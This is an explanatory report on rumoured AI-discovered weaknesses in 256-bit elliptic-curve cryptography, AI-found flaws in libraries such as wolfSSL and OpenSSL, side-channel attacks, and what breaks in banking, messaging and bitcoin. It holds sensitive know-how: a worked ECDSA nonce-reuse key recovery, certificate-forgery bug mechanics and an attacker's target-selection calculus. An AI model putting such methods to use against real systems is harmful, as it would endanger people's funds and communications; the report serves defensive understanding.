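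The upper limit is more convincing than the lower one. Someone who breaks a certificate authority's key can impersonate any website, rather than only the one site they could impersonate by breaking that site's key. Google may simply accept more risk for individual sites while they replace their keys.

### What the press has reported

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and author, was the first well-known person to name P-256 citing a source. int08h quotes an addition to his blog post of 3 December, in which he wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that he did not know the details and that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

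On 7 December *The New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which researchers had told AI models to look for weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Anthropic had known of this one since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced it in November. The newspaper's sources said the threat was more than theoretical and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. They did not say how severe the threat was.

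The sources also said the attack affects only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. That could mean 256-bit curves rather than 384-bit ones, which would match Valsorda's reading. It could also mean a narrower group of curves, or a particular way of using them.

On 6 December, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported that the foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had urged users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds. The foundation said that today's computers could attack the cryptography behind such services, but that ordinary wallets were safe. Tornado Cash uses pairing-based cryptography, which was on the NSA's list. But ordinary Ethereum wallets also use a 256-bit curve, so an attack that weakened all such curves equally should worry their owners too.

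One possible explanation is that pairing-friendly curves are easier to attack. Another is the amount of computation an attack needs. The security of Tornado Cash depends on secret numbers used once to set up the whole system, so a single very large calculation might put everyone's deposits at risk, whereas an attacker would normally have to break ordinary wallets one at a time. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the method.

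### What the one-third rumour would mean

The most specific claim about the attack is among the least well supported. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Eli Ben-Sasson, chief executive of the blockchain company StarkWare, made the equivalent estimate that the work of an attack grows with the cube root of the group size instead of the square root. EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026) notes that no public algorithm supports his estimate. He and Cook may have heard the same rumour, so their agreement adds little evidence.

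The middle column below uses figures from ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* and the site's list of past attempts. The last column shows what those figures would be if the rumour were true.

| Curve | Steps with Pollard's rho | Steps if the rumour is right |
|---|---|---|
| P-160 (obsolete, used as a test) | 2^80 | 2^53 |
| Ed25519 | 2^126 | 2^84 |
| P-256 | 2^128 | 2^85 |
| P-384 | 2^192 | 2^128 |
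| P-521 | 2^261 | 2^174 |

The weakness would cut the work of finding a P-256 key by a factor of about 7 trillion. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would then need about 18 months to find one. P-384 would have the 128 bits of security that people had expected from P-256, which would explain why the NSA still accepts it.

Cook estimates that the energy for 2^85 steps would cost around $100 million per key, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion. His figure assumes very efficient hardware. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, $100 million buys two billion kilowatt-hours, or about 0.15 billionths of a joule per step. That is only about ten times what a good bitcoin-mining chip uses per hash, and each step of an attack on a curve involves several multiplications of 256-bit numbers. Graphics cards would use far more energy, so an attacker would probably have to design and manufacture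 special chips, and Cook's estimate leaves out the cost of doing so. Finding one key in a year at this efficiency would take about 230 megawatts, as much as a large data centre uses.

Few attackers other than governments could afford this, and they would have to choose their targets carefully. Each connection to a bank uses new key shares, so breaking one reveals only one session. A certificate authority's signing key would be worth much more, because it stays in use for years and would let an attacker impersonate any website.

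The rumour also omits most of what determines the attack's cost. If each step took a thousand times as much work as a step of Pollard's rho, the security would be about 95 bits instead of 85, and Cook's range would become $10 billion to $1 trillion. Unlike Pollard's rho, the attack might also need an enormous amount of memory.

int08h asks what else the attacker needs besides the public key. She might need many signatures from the same device, for example, or a giant table calculated in advance. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in 2013 that a table can already bring the work for each P-256 key down to about 2^85 steps. But preparing it takes about 2^171 steps, which makes their method useless in practice. If the AI companies have made the preparation affordable, each further key might be much cheaper than the first.

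The companies could demonstrate the attack without revealing how it works by breaking the smaller curve P-160. With Pollard's rho, a thousand graphics cards, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 38,000 years to do this. If the rumour is right and the attack adds little overhead, the same cards would need about three hours. Anyone could check the answer in a fraction of a second, and the result would be hard to explain without a new method. It would not show exactly how much security P-256 had lost.

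### The attacks that researchers have published

Some posts claiming that elliptic curves are broken refer to other work, which is public. After OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers in Bochum adapted the idea to elliptic curves. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a short item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that the expected number of steps in their attack on a curve over b-bit numbers is 2 raised to a constant times b/(log b)^(1/4).

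If the constant were exactly 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take about 2^152 steps for a 256-bit curve, more than Pollard's rho needs. It would be faster only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. The real constant could be much larger.

A group at Zhejiang University later published a version that does not rely on random choices. Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), calculated that, for P-256, one stage alone would take far more computation than Pollard's rho. He saw no reason to lower the estimate of about 128 bits of security, though he left open whether someone could speed up that stage. The Root.cz item suggests that these papers might explain Schneier's remark and the NSA's preference for larger curves. That seems unlikely, because on Kanno's figures neither paper gives an attacker any advantage against P-256.

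### How urgent is it?

Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the government's advice. Soghoian reports that Joyce considers the move to post-quantum cryptography a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The disagreement is mainly about how fast to move. Someone could accept all of Valsorda's technical conclusions and still agree with Joyce, because an attack costing $100 million per key is not an emergency for most organisations.

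Whitehouse also saw no immediate threat. He did not expect that criminals could exploit the discovery, and said that the public should not worry about their bank accounts. The NCSC urged organisations to follow its existing timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse has had access to classified information, so his comments are fairly good evidence that the attack still takes a lot of computation. Well-funded criminals could break P-256 if doing so took only 2^60 steps.

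But his reassurance covers only the current attack. Valsorda suggests that a threat could be immediate but limited if only a few organisations can pay for it, and could spread as others improve the method. NIST plans to bring forward the dates for retiring older algorithms, and Chrome's deadline in March is three months away. Both suggest that officials and engineers don't want to rely on the attack staying expensive.

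Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, gave the most cautious advice. He said that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious, and he recommended assuming that RSA is affected as well as elliptic curves. The briefing gives his advice more weight than an outsider's guess, but he was recommending a precaution and did not report that anyone had broken RSA.

The other evidence suggests that RSA is unaffected. The NSA still accepts it as a temporary measure, Cook heard that nothing had changed for RSA, and Wang, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that the discovery does not affect it. An attack on elliptic curves would not automatically help anyone factor large numbers. But Anthropic and OpenAI referred to "weaknesses" in the plural and have not said how many they found.

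An organisation already moving to post-quantum cryptography has to replace RSA too, so Prince's advice changes little for it. The advice matters more to an organisation that needs a temporary replacement for P-256 signatures. P-384 is faster than RSA-3072 and has shorter keys, but a better version of the same attack could weaken it further. That attack would probably not affect RSA-3072, which relies on a different problem, although the separate break Prince has in mind would defeat it.

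## Flaws in cryptographic software and hardware

Even if the rumours about P-256 are right, recovering one key might cost an attacker $100 million. A mistake in the software that uses the key can give her the same result for almost nothing. Most programs rely on a shared library such as OpenSSL, wolfSSL or Botan for encryption, so one mistake in a library can affect many products.

### Certificate checks that accept forgeries

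When the customer's browser checks the bank's certificate, it hashes the contents and tests the certificate authority's signature against the resulting digest. wolfSSL, a library common in small devices, chose the hashing method based on a field in the certificate and the signature test based on the type of the authority's key, but never checked that the two matched. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, some mismatched pairs made the library skip the hashing and test the signature against an empty digest. The signature then didn't depend on the certificate's contents, so an attacker who knew only an authority's public key could forge a certificate for any website.

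Claude found the flaw, and wolfSSL's developers released a patch 13 days after Anthropic reported it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194*, the official record, rates it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. CISA's assessment of 21 April 2026 listed no known exploitation.

Botan had a different mistake with a similar effect. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), a function that seemed to report whether a certificate was already trusted compared only the name on it and, if present, its key identifier. An attacker can copy both onto her own certificate. The function was harmless until version 3.11.0, when the developers made another part of the library depend on it.

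### A nonce used twice

Every ECDSA signature needs a fresh random number k, the nonce, which must also stay secret. Let d be the private key, h the digest of the message treated as a number, and n the number of elements in the curve's group. The signer computes the point kG, takes its x-coordinate as r, and finds the number s for which

s·k = h + r·d,

keeping only remainders after division by n. The signature is the pair (r, s).

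Anyone who sees a signature and its message knows s, h and r. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. If the signer uses the same k for a second message, r is the same again, and the attacker has two equations with the same two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes d:

(s₂ − s₁)·k = h₂ − h₁.

This gives her k, and either of the original equations then gives her d.

Suppose the bank's server uses the 19-element group from the previous section and a private key of 7, and signs digests of 5 and 11 with k = 3 both times. Since 3G = (10, 6), r is 10 in both signatures, and the values of s are 6 and 8. The attacker sees the repeated 10 and subtracts one signature's equation from the other to get (8 − 6)·k = 11 − 5, so k is 3. The equation for the first signature is then 6×3 = 5 + 10d, so 10d must leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 19. The only number below 19 that fits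 is 7, the private key.

On a full-size curve this takes a fraction of a second, and a larger curve gives no protection. Sony used the same nonce for every signature on its PlayStation 3 software, and in 2010 a group of hackers showed that they could calculate the signing key. In 2013 a faulty random number generator in Android made some Bitcoin wallets repeat nonces, and thieves emptied them.

Nonces can reveal the key even if they never repeat. If signing takes slightly longer for some nonces than for others, an attacker who times many signatures learns a little about each nonce, and can combine that information into a lattice problem whose solution is the key. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists a leak of this type that the developers fixed in September 2026. They rated it Low because the timing differences are tiny and P-256, P-384 and P-521 are unaffected.

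Ciphers need fresh nonces too. In June, OpenSSL (2026) announced that one way of calling the AES-OCB encryption mode ignored the nonce that the program supplied, so every message under a given key was encrypted with the same nonce. This could expose the messages' contents and, in some programs, let an attacker forge messages after capturing one. TLS doesn't use this mode, and OpenSSL's documentation already advised programmers against that call.

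### Memory errors

Much cryptographic software is written in C, a language that lets a program read or write beyond the space reserved for a piece of data. The best-known flaw of this kind is Heartbleed, which was in OpenSSL and became public in 2014. A visitor could ask a server to echo a short message while claiming it was up to 64 kilobytes long. The server sent back the message and whatever came after it in memory, which sometimes included passwords or private keys.

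In September 2026, OpenSSL's developers fixed a related flaw that they rated high-severity. It affected DTLS, a version of TLS for connections where data can get lost, such as video calls. If OpenSSL had to pause halfway through sending one message, a timer could make it resend an earlier one. The code didn't go back to the start of the earlier message, so it could read past the end and send leftover memory unencrypted. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reported no attacks.

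### Predictable random numbers

In 2006 Debian's developers removed code that mixed unpredictable data into the random number generator in their version of OpenSSL, because a testing tool had flagged the code. Without it, the generator's only varying input was the number the operating system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values. A computer could therefore generate only about 32,768 different keys of any given type and size.

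The keys were the right length and looked random, but they had about 15 bits of security. An attacker could generate the full list in advance and look up any public key in it. The 2008 update corrected the generator, but keys already made with it were still weak, so people had to find and replace every one.

### What AI systems have found

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found weaknesses in several of the most widely used cryptographic libraries. The weaknesses, all programming mistakes, affected TLS, AES-GCM (a common way of using AES) and SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages.

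The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave Claude a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Claude first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of Claude then examined one file each, starting with the highest scores, and ran the program to test for suspected flaws. A final copy discarded reports that were correct but trivial. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. The researchers gave no such figure for a cryptographic library.

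Memory errors are easy to confirm, because a standard tool can detect when a program touches memory it shouldn't. A missing signature check gives no such signal, since the library still works correctly for honest users. Older automated tools feed in random data and wait for a crash, so they tend to miss this kind of flaw. Language models can compare what the code does with what it is supposed to do. Anthropic lists 13 public records of flaws in wolfSSL that its models found. Six are for memory errors, and seven are for failures of the cryptography itself, including a decryption function that never checked whether anyone had altered the message.

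OpenSSL has the longest public record of flaws found by AI. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, by a researcher at the security company AISLE, cites industry estimates that the library encrypts at least two-thirds of internet traffic. *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025) reports that AISLE's AI system found three of the four OpenSSL flaws that had received official identifiers that year by late October. In January 2026 the developers fixed twelve more. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's staff with finding all twelve, one jointly with an outside researcher, and with helping to write five of the fixes. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE as saying it found 13 of the 14 flaws assigned identifiers for 2025. By April, AISLE's total had reached 20.

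The danger was smaller than these totals suggest. Of the January flaws, one was rated High, one Moderate and ten Low, and most could at worst crash a program. AISLE says three dated from 1998 to 2000, but the High one was much newer.

The table shows some of the more serious flaws that AI systems found. It also includes the AES-OCB flaw, which an Anthropic employee reported, but OpenSSL does not say whether an AI found it.

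| Flaw | Severity | Age when fixed | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL: accepts forged certificates | Critical | not given | 13 days |
| Botan: accepts forged certificates | Critical | new in version 3.11.0 | not given |
| OpenSSL: writes past reserved memory when reading an encrypted message | High | over 4 years | up to about 4 months |
| OpenSSL: uses memory it has already released when checking a signed message | High | at least 11 years | 43 days |
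| OpenSSL: ignores the nonce in AES-OCB | Moderate | almost 5 years | 54 days |

A delay of several weeks matters more when many people are searching the same code. The June advisory includes a flaw that let an attacker alter an encrypted message so that OpenSSL skipped the check for tampering. Four people reported it independently, the first on 12 March and the last on 28 May, and the fix came on 9 June. An attacker could also have found it in the 89 days between the first report and the fix.

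The number of reported flaws has kept rising. Between 13 August and 17 November 2026, OpenSSL published 31 flaws affecting version 3.5, and rated 27 Low severity, three Moderate and one High. It names the finders but not their tools, so the number found with AI is unknown. Eleven were in the code for QUIC, a newer protocol, which suggests that developers are adding flaws as well as removing old ones. The move to post-quantum cryptography will also add new code. Anthropic's list already includes a memory error in the libgcrypt library's implementation of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme.

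Volunteers and small teams maintain much of this software, and they have to read every report. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Outpaces Remediation Efforts* says that reports to OpenSSL rose from nine a month to 70, and that more than 400 reports in a year led to 43 published flaws. ThreatCluster is a news aggregator, so these figures are less reliable than OpenSSL's own lists. Anthropic's figures for open-source software of all kinds also suggest that fixes lag behind reports. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight.

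### Reading a key from a chip's power use

A chip can leak its key even if its software has no mistakes. The power the chip draws depends slightly on the data it is handling, and an attacker can record that power as a trace, a list of thousands of measurements taken during one encryption. Researchers have recovered keys from such traces since the 1990s. Neural networks have made the analysis easier because they can learn which parts of a trace matter.

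The attacker first trains a network on traces from a similar device whose key she knows. In the first round of AES, the chip combines each byte of the plaintext with a byte of the key and looks up the result in the S-box. The network learns to assign a probability to each of the 256 possible S-box outputs based on the trace. If the attacker knows the plaintext byte, each output corresponds to exactly one key byte, so she has a probability for every possible key byte.

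One trace is usually too noisy to identify the correct byte, so the attacker multiplies each candidate's probabilities across many traces. Suppose the correct byte typically gets a probability of 1/200 and each wrong one gets 1/256. The correct byte then looks only 1.28 times as likely as a wrong one after one trace, but 1.28^100 times as likely, or about 50 billion, after 100 traces.

Unlike trial decryption, power measurements let an attacker check each key byte separately. She can use the same traces for all 16 bytes, so she compares 16 × 256 = 4,096 possibilities instead of 2^128.

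The usual defence is masking. The chip splits each secret bit into several random bits, called shares, that combine to give the original. It chooses new shares every time and never handles the secret bit directly, so the attacker must read all the shares to learn anything. Suppose noise lets her read a bit correctly only 60% of the time. Without masking, she needs a few dozen traces to be fairly sure of the secret bit. With six shares, her combined guess is right about 50.003% of the time, and she needs hundreds of millions of traces.

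Masking works much less well on a chip with little noise. An attacker who reads each of six shares correctly 99.9% of the time can still combine them into the right value 99.4% of the time. In a paper presented in 2023, Elena Dubrova and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm attacked masked software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, on a common type of small processor. They trained a neural network against a version with few shares, then reused part of it against versions with more. Even with six shares, the networks recovered each bit of the secret message with a probability above 99%. An attacker who recovers all 256 bits can compute the shared key.

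This attack requires physical access, because the attacker has to connect measuring equipment to the device while it decrypts. The attacker also needs a similar device for training. This is realistic for a stolen bank card, a hardware wallet or a car key, but nobody can do it to a bank's server over the internet.

### Comparison with mathematical attacks

Software flaws are usually the cheapest to find and use. Anthropic spent a fifth as much searching an entire operating system for flaws as it spent on either the HAWK or the AES attack. Using a flaw such as the one in wolfSSL costs almost nothing. Basic equipment for measuring a device's power use costs a few hundred dollars, but the attacker has to get hold of each device.

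Software flaws don't reach as far as mathematical attacks. Each affects only certain versions of one library, often only in unusual configurations.

But software is easier to repair, since a patch can be ready within weeks, whereas replacing a primitive takes years. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that even the two companies that found the December weaknesses don't expect to finish switching their own systems until mid-2027. Still, a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues note that much real harm comes from flaws that already have patches.

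A hardware flaw can be as hard to fix as a mathematical one. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed that Infineon security chips leaked information about ECDSA nonces through their electromagnetic emissions, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 14 years. Some YubiKeys, small devices used for logging in, contained these chips. Their software could not be updated, so owners had to buy new ones to remove the flaw.

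Implementation flaws have caused more of the known breaches. Within days of Heartbleed's announcement, someone used the bug to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The security firm TrustedSec reported that intruders also used it to get into Community Health Systems, an American hospital company that lost the records of 4.5 million patients.

Mathematical attacks have had real victims too. The clearest case is Flame, spyware discovered in 2012. Its makers used a collision in the old hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft signature and disguise the program as a Windows update. Intelligence agencies rarely reveal when they have broken a cipher, so other cases may have stayed secret.

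## What fails in banking, messaging and cryptocurrency when a cipher fails

The harm from a mathematical attack depends on what the recovered key controls. Suppose an attacker can calculate the private key for any public key on a 256-bit elliptic curve for $10 million per key. That is the bottom of Cook's range for the weakness reported in December, whose details remain secret. Suppose also that each key takes several weeks on ordinary computers, that breaking one key doesn't make the next cheaper, and that AES, hash functions, RSA and ML-KEM remain secure.

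### Banking

A connection to a bank's website uses public-key cryptography during setup and AES after that. If the attacker recorded a session whose key exchange used only an elliptic curve, she could spend $10 million to decrypt that one visit. She might find a balance, a password and a login token that expired weeks ago. If the browser and the bank also used ML-KEM, breaking the elliptic curve would not let her decrypt the session.

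If the key behind the bank's certificate is on P-256, it is more useful to her. With it, she could pose as the bank to any customers whose traffic she can redirect, for example through a Wi-Fi network she runs, and pass their passwords and one-time codes to the real bank as they type them. She would have to act quickly if the bank makes a new key each time it renews the certificate. Browser makers have limited new website certificates to 200 days since March 2026 and will cut the limit to 100 days in March 2027.

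Banks pay each other by sending signed messages over closed networks such as SWIFT. They keep the signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without releasing it. A module stops thieves from copying the key, but this attacker calculates it from the public key. Her method does not work against RSA, but if the bank signs with a 256-bit curve, she can produce payment orders with valid signatures. She still needs access to the network to send them. Her attack cannot recover the symmetric keys that protect PINs, which the modules also hold.

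Card payments depend mostly on symmetric cryptography. Each chip card shares a secret key with the bank that issued it. For each purchase, the chip uses that key to compute a code from the amount and other details, and the bank checks the code before approving the payment. Public-key cryptography matters mainly when a terminal checks a card without contacting the bank, and cards have generally used RSA for this. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would therefore not let anyone clone most of the cards now in use.

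A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a forged payment will succeed. In February 2016 thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 properly authenticated SWIFT orders for a total of $951 million. The Fed carried out five, worth $101 million, and held back the rest. Another bank queried a misspelled name on one of the five, a payment of $20 million, and Bangladesh got that money back. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

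Those thieves used stolen access rather than breaking a cipher, but banks would use the same defences against a forged signature: payment limits, staff who query odd requests, and the power to freeze or return money. The defences saved more than 90% of what the thieves asked for. The thieves still got $81 million, so an attacker who had paid $10 million for a key would have made a large profit. Large transfers between banks are therefore a more likely target than customers' accounts, where daily limits cap the loss and the bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment.

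JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard reported attacks involving outside suppliers in November 2026. Nobody has publicly linked the attacks to weak cryptography, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

### Messaging

Once an attacker has read a message, nobody can make it secret again, whereas a bank can reverse a payment. Attackers can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a method, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Edoardo Persichetti, who researches cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that this mainly threatens information that must stay confidential for a long time. It matters much less for brief exchanges such as logging in to a bank.

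The cost of reading recorded traffic depends on how many keys protect it. Many servers once used one RSA key to protect every session, so anyone who recovered that key could read years of recordings. If each session uses a fresh key, the attacker has to pay to break each one. For a customer who connected to a bank once a day for a year, reading every session would mean breaking 365 keys, at a cost of $3.65 billion.

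The messaging app Signal also changes keys within a conversation. In its original design, the two phones begin by combining several Diffie-Hellman exchanges, and an attacker must recover two private keys, at a total cost of $20 million, to read the opening messages. After that, whenever the conversation changes direction, the replying phone sends a new key share, and both phones mix the resulting secret into the previous one. The attacker can't skip to later messages, because each secret depends on all the earlier ones. Each recovered private key covers two changes of direction, so reading a conversation with 200 replies would take about 100 keys and cost about $1 billion.

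Signal and Apple have since added post-quantum protection. In 2023 Signal began adding a secret from Kyber, ML-KEM's forerunner, to the opening key agreement. Every later key depends on that secret, so breaking the elliptic curves is no longer enough to read recorded messages. In October 2025 Signal announced that phones would also exchange new post-quantum secrets during a conversation. If someone copies the keys from a phone, the next new secret stops them from reading later messages, even if they can break the curves. Apple's iMessage has used Kyber for both the opening key agreement and the later exchanges since March 2024.

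These upgrades protect only messages sent after both people had them, so recordings of earlier messages can still be decrypted at the prices above. The upgrades also still rely on elliptic curves to confirm who is at the other end. An attacker could recover someone's long-term identity key for $10 million. If she could also interfere with the service that delivers the messages, she could impersonate that person in new conversations. The key would not let her read old messages.

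### How a signature moves bitcoin

Owning bitcoin means knowing a private key. The blockchain is a public record of every payment. It lists each amount of bitcoin with a condition for spending it, usually a signature that matches a particular public key. To pay someone, the owner signs a transaction that assigns the bitcoin to the recipient's address. Computers on the network check the signature, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a batch of transactions, called a block, to the record.

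A forged signature that passes this check has the same effect as a real one. In traditional finance a thief usually has to get past several safeguards, but a single forgery on a blockchain can cause a permanent loss, as *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out. No company runs the bitcoin network, so the victim has nobody to ask for a refund. Users could in principle agree to rewrite the record. Ethereum's users did this after a large theft in 2016, but some objected and kept using the old record as a separate currency.

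The attacker can't start until she knows the public key, and some types of address hide it.

| Type of address | What the blockchain records at first | When the public key becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pay-to-public-key, common in 2009 and 2010 | The key itself | As soon as bitcoin arrives |
| Addresses beginning with 1, 3 or bc1q | A hash of the key or of the spending conditions | When the owner first spends from the address |
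| Taproot addresses, beginning with bc1p | The key itself | As soon as bitcoin arrives |

Bitcoin's last upgrade made this problem worse by introducing Taproot, the newest type in general use. The hashed types protect an owner who uses each address once. After the first payment from an address, its key stays public, and any bitcoin left there or sent there later is at risk. Exchanges and merchants often reuse addresses because a fixed address is convenient.

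Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, estimate that about 6 million bitcoins, or 30% of the supply, have visible public keys. Owners could move about 3.7 million of these to safer addresses. The other 2.3 million have not moved for years, and their owners have probably lost the keys or died. Babbush and colleagues estimate the exposed total at about 6.9 million, including 1.7 million in pay-to-public-key form.

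The rest of the supply is at risk only between the moment an owner announces a payment and the moment it enters a block. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a fast quantum computer could find a key in about nine minutes, which would sometimes be soon enough. An attacker who needs weeks would be too late. She could try using more machines to finish sooner. But if the whole $10 million went to electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, each key would take 200 million kilowatt-hours. Using that much in ten minutes would require 1,200 gigawatts, about a third of the world's average electricity output.

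### Changing bitcoin's signature scheme

Bitcoin's developers can write a new signature scheme, but they can't make anyone use it. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (3 December 2026), Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027. The nine signatories, who all work on bitcoin, stressed that adoption would depend on its users. If a new scheme were adopted, every owner would then have to move their bitcoin to a new kind of address.

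Gershteyn and Alber think a bitcoin migration begun promptly in 2026 would finish between about 2029 and 2031, and they consider agreement a bigger obstacle than the technology. Tyler Winklevoss, co-founder of the exchange Gemini, argued that bitcoin's price reflects doubt about whether it can upgrade within six to twelve months. That doubt seems reasonable, since the last upgrade took three years.

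Users will probably argue about the size of the new signatures. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature is almost 40 times as long as the ones bitcoin uses now, so far fewer payments would fit in each block. Earlier proposals that required more data split the community and led to rival currencies.

The dormant coins are a harder problem, because nobody can move them. Users can leave them alone, in which case anyone who can break the curve can eventually take them, or change the rules to make them unspendable, which destroys the property of any owner who still has the key. Babbush and colleagues discuss a third option, in which governments would license people to recover abandoned coins, much as they regulate the salvage of sunken treasure.

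### The fall in bitcoin's price

Bitcoin reached a record of more than $126,000 in October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). It was already falling before the December warnings. A caption in Cabral's *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (2026) dates the decline from a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October.

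The US agencies issued their statement on 2 December. The next day bitcoin fell almost 14% before recovering slightly, and on 4 December it dropped below $50,000. It reached a low of $40,906.74 on 5 December, about half its price on 4 November, according to CNBC figures in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). By 7 December it had recovered to about $47,600, ABC News reported in *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026).

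Fear about encryption clearly contributed to bitcoin's fall. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000 as AI threat to encryption sends investors into* (2026) reported that Zcash, a currency with post-quantum products in development, rose by around 30% in a day while bitcoin fell. If investors had only been avoiding risky assets, Zcash should have fallen too. But Deutsche Bank also blamed expected interest rate rises.

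A false rumour may have added to the selling. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli posted that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve anything a quantum computer can. OpenAI denied it that evening, and the price kept falling.

None of this is evidence of a theft. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment company CoinShares, wrote that there had "been no demonstrated attack that compromises Bitcoin", and the nine developers said they knew of no concrete attack. They also said they had no inside information, so their statement doesn't rule out a secret attack. Because the blockchain is public, a series of thefts would probably show up as payments from addresses inactive since 2009 or 2010. One such payment would prove little, because the real owner might have made it.

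Cameron Winklevoss, Gemini's other co-founder, offered a different reassurance, that bitcoin uses a curve called secp256k1 rather than P-256. This is true but not very comforting, because the two curves are the same size and an attack might work on both. The Ethereum Foundation's statement about ordinary wallets is more reassuring, because those wallets also use secp256k1, but it may mean only that breaking them one at a time costs too much.

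Even without a theft, the panic cut Bitcoin's price by roughly $20,000 per coin between 1 December and its low on 5 December, or about $400 billion across some 20 million coins. At the low, all 6 million exposed coins were worth about $246 billion.

### Forged certificates and software updates

Elliptic-curve signatures also protect software updates, electronic passports, remote logins to servers and secure boot, in which a device checks its operating system before starting it. A key that signs updates is especially valuable because every device that trusts it will accept whatever it signs, often for years. Flame's makers exploited this kind of trust when they forged a Microsoft signature.

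The attacker still has to deliver her forged update, either by breaking into the update server or by redirecting the victims' traffic. If the updates travel over TLS, she may need a second key to redirect the traffic. The maker can usually recover by replacing the signing key, but some chips have the public key built in permanently, and the only complete remedy for those is new hardware.

With a certificate authority's P-256 key, she could issue a certificate for any website. Chrome and Safari accept a certificate only if it has signed receipts from at least two public logs. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. She could enter the forged certificate in the logs and hope nobody noticed. But the logs generally sign with P-256 too, so she could instead break the keys of two logs and forge the receipts, and the certificate would not appear in any log. Breaking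 all three keys would cost $30 million.

Long-lived keys like these justify the most caution. Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026) that the NSA's advice to use RSA-3072 or P-384 was for such "roots of trust", the keys that all the others in a system depend on.

### Which targets come first

A thief can expect a profit only if

p × V > n × C,

where V is the value she could take, p is her chance of keeping it, n is the number of keys she must break and C is the price per key. At $10 million a key, an exposed bitcoin address has to hold at least 244 bitcoins to be worth attacking, even if she is certain of selling them at $41,000 each.

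Few addresses hold that much. Babbush and colleagues ranked the exposed addresses by value and found that, starting at around number 6,000, many hold 50 bitcoins each, the reward for early mining. Each of these is worth about $2 million, so a thief who spent $10 million to break one would lose about $8 million. An address holding 10,000 bitcoins would be worth $410 million. Even with a one-in-ten chance of turning those coins into money, she could expect $41 million for the same $10 million.

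If spending from an address requires signatures from three different keys, an attacker has to do three times as much work. But breaking one key can also expose many addresses. Some owners give a portfolio-tracking app an "extended public key", which lets it work out all their addresses. Anyone who has this and breaks one ordinary key from the same set can often calculate the others without having to break them.

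The table compares several targets at $10 million a key and at a price a thousand times lower.

| Target | Keys needed | Cost at $10 million a key | Cost at $10,000 a key | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded visit to a bank's website | 1 | $10 million | $10,000 | One customer's session |
| Address with 50 bitcoins | 1 | $10 million | $10,000 | About $2 million |
| Address with 10,000 bitcoins | 1 | $10 million | $10,000 | About $410 million |
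| Website certificate missing from the logs | 3 | $30 million | $30,000 | Power to impersonate any website |
| Signal conversation with 200 replies, without post-quantum protection | About 100 | $1 billion | $1 million | The whole conversation |

At the higher price, a thief would target the largest exposed bitcoin addresses and perhaps payments between banks. An intelligence agency doesn't need to make a profit, but it would still have to choose its targets. It would probably start with certificate and update keys, because each gives access to many victims, and then move on to a few exceptionally valuable recordings.

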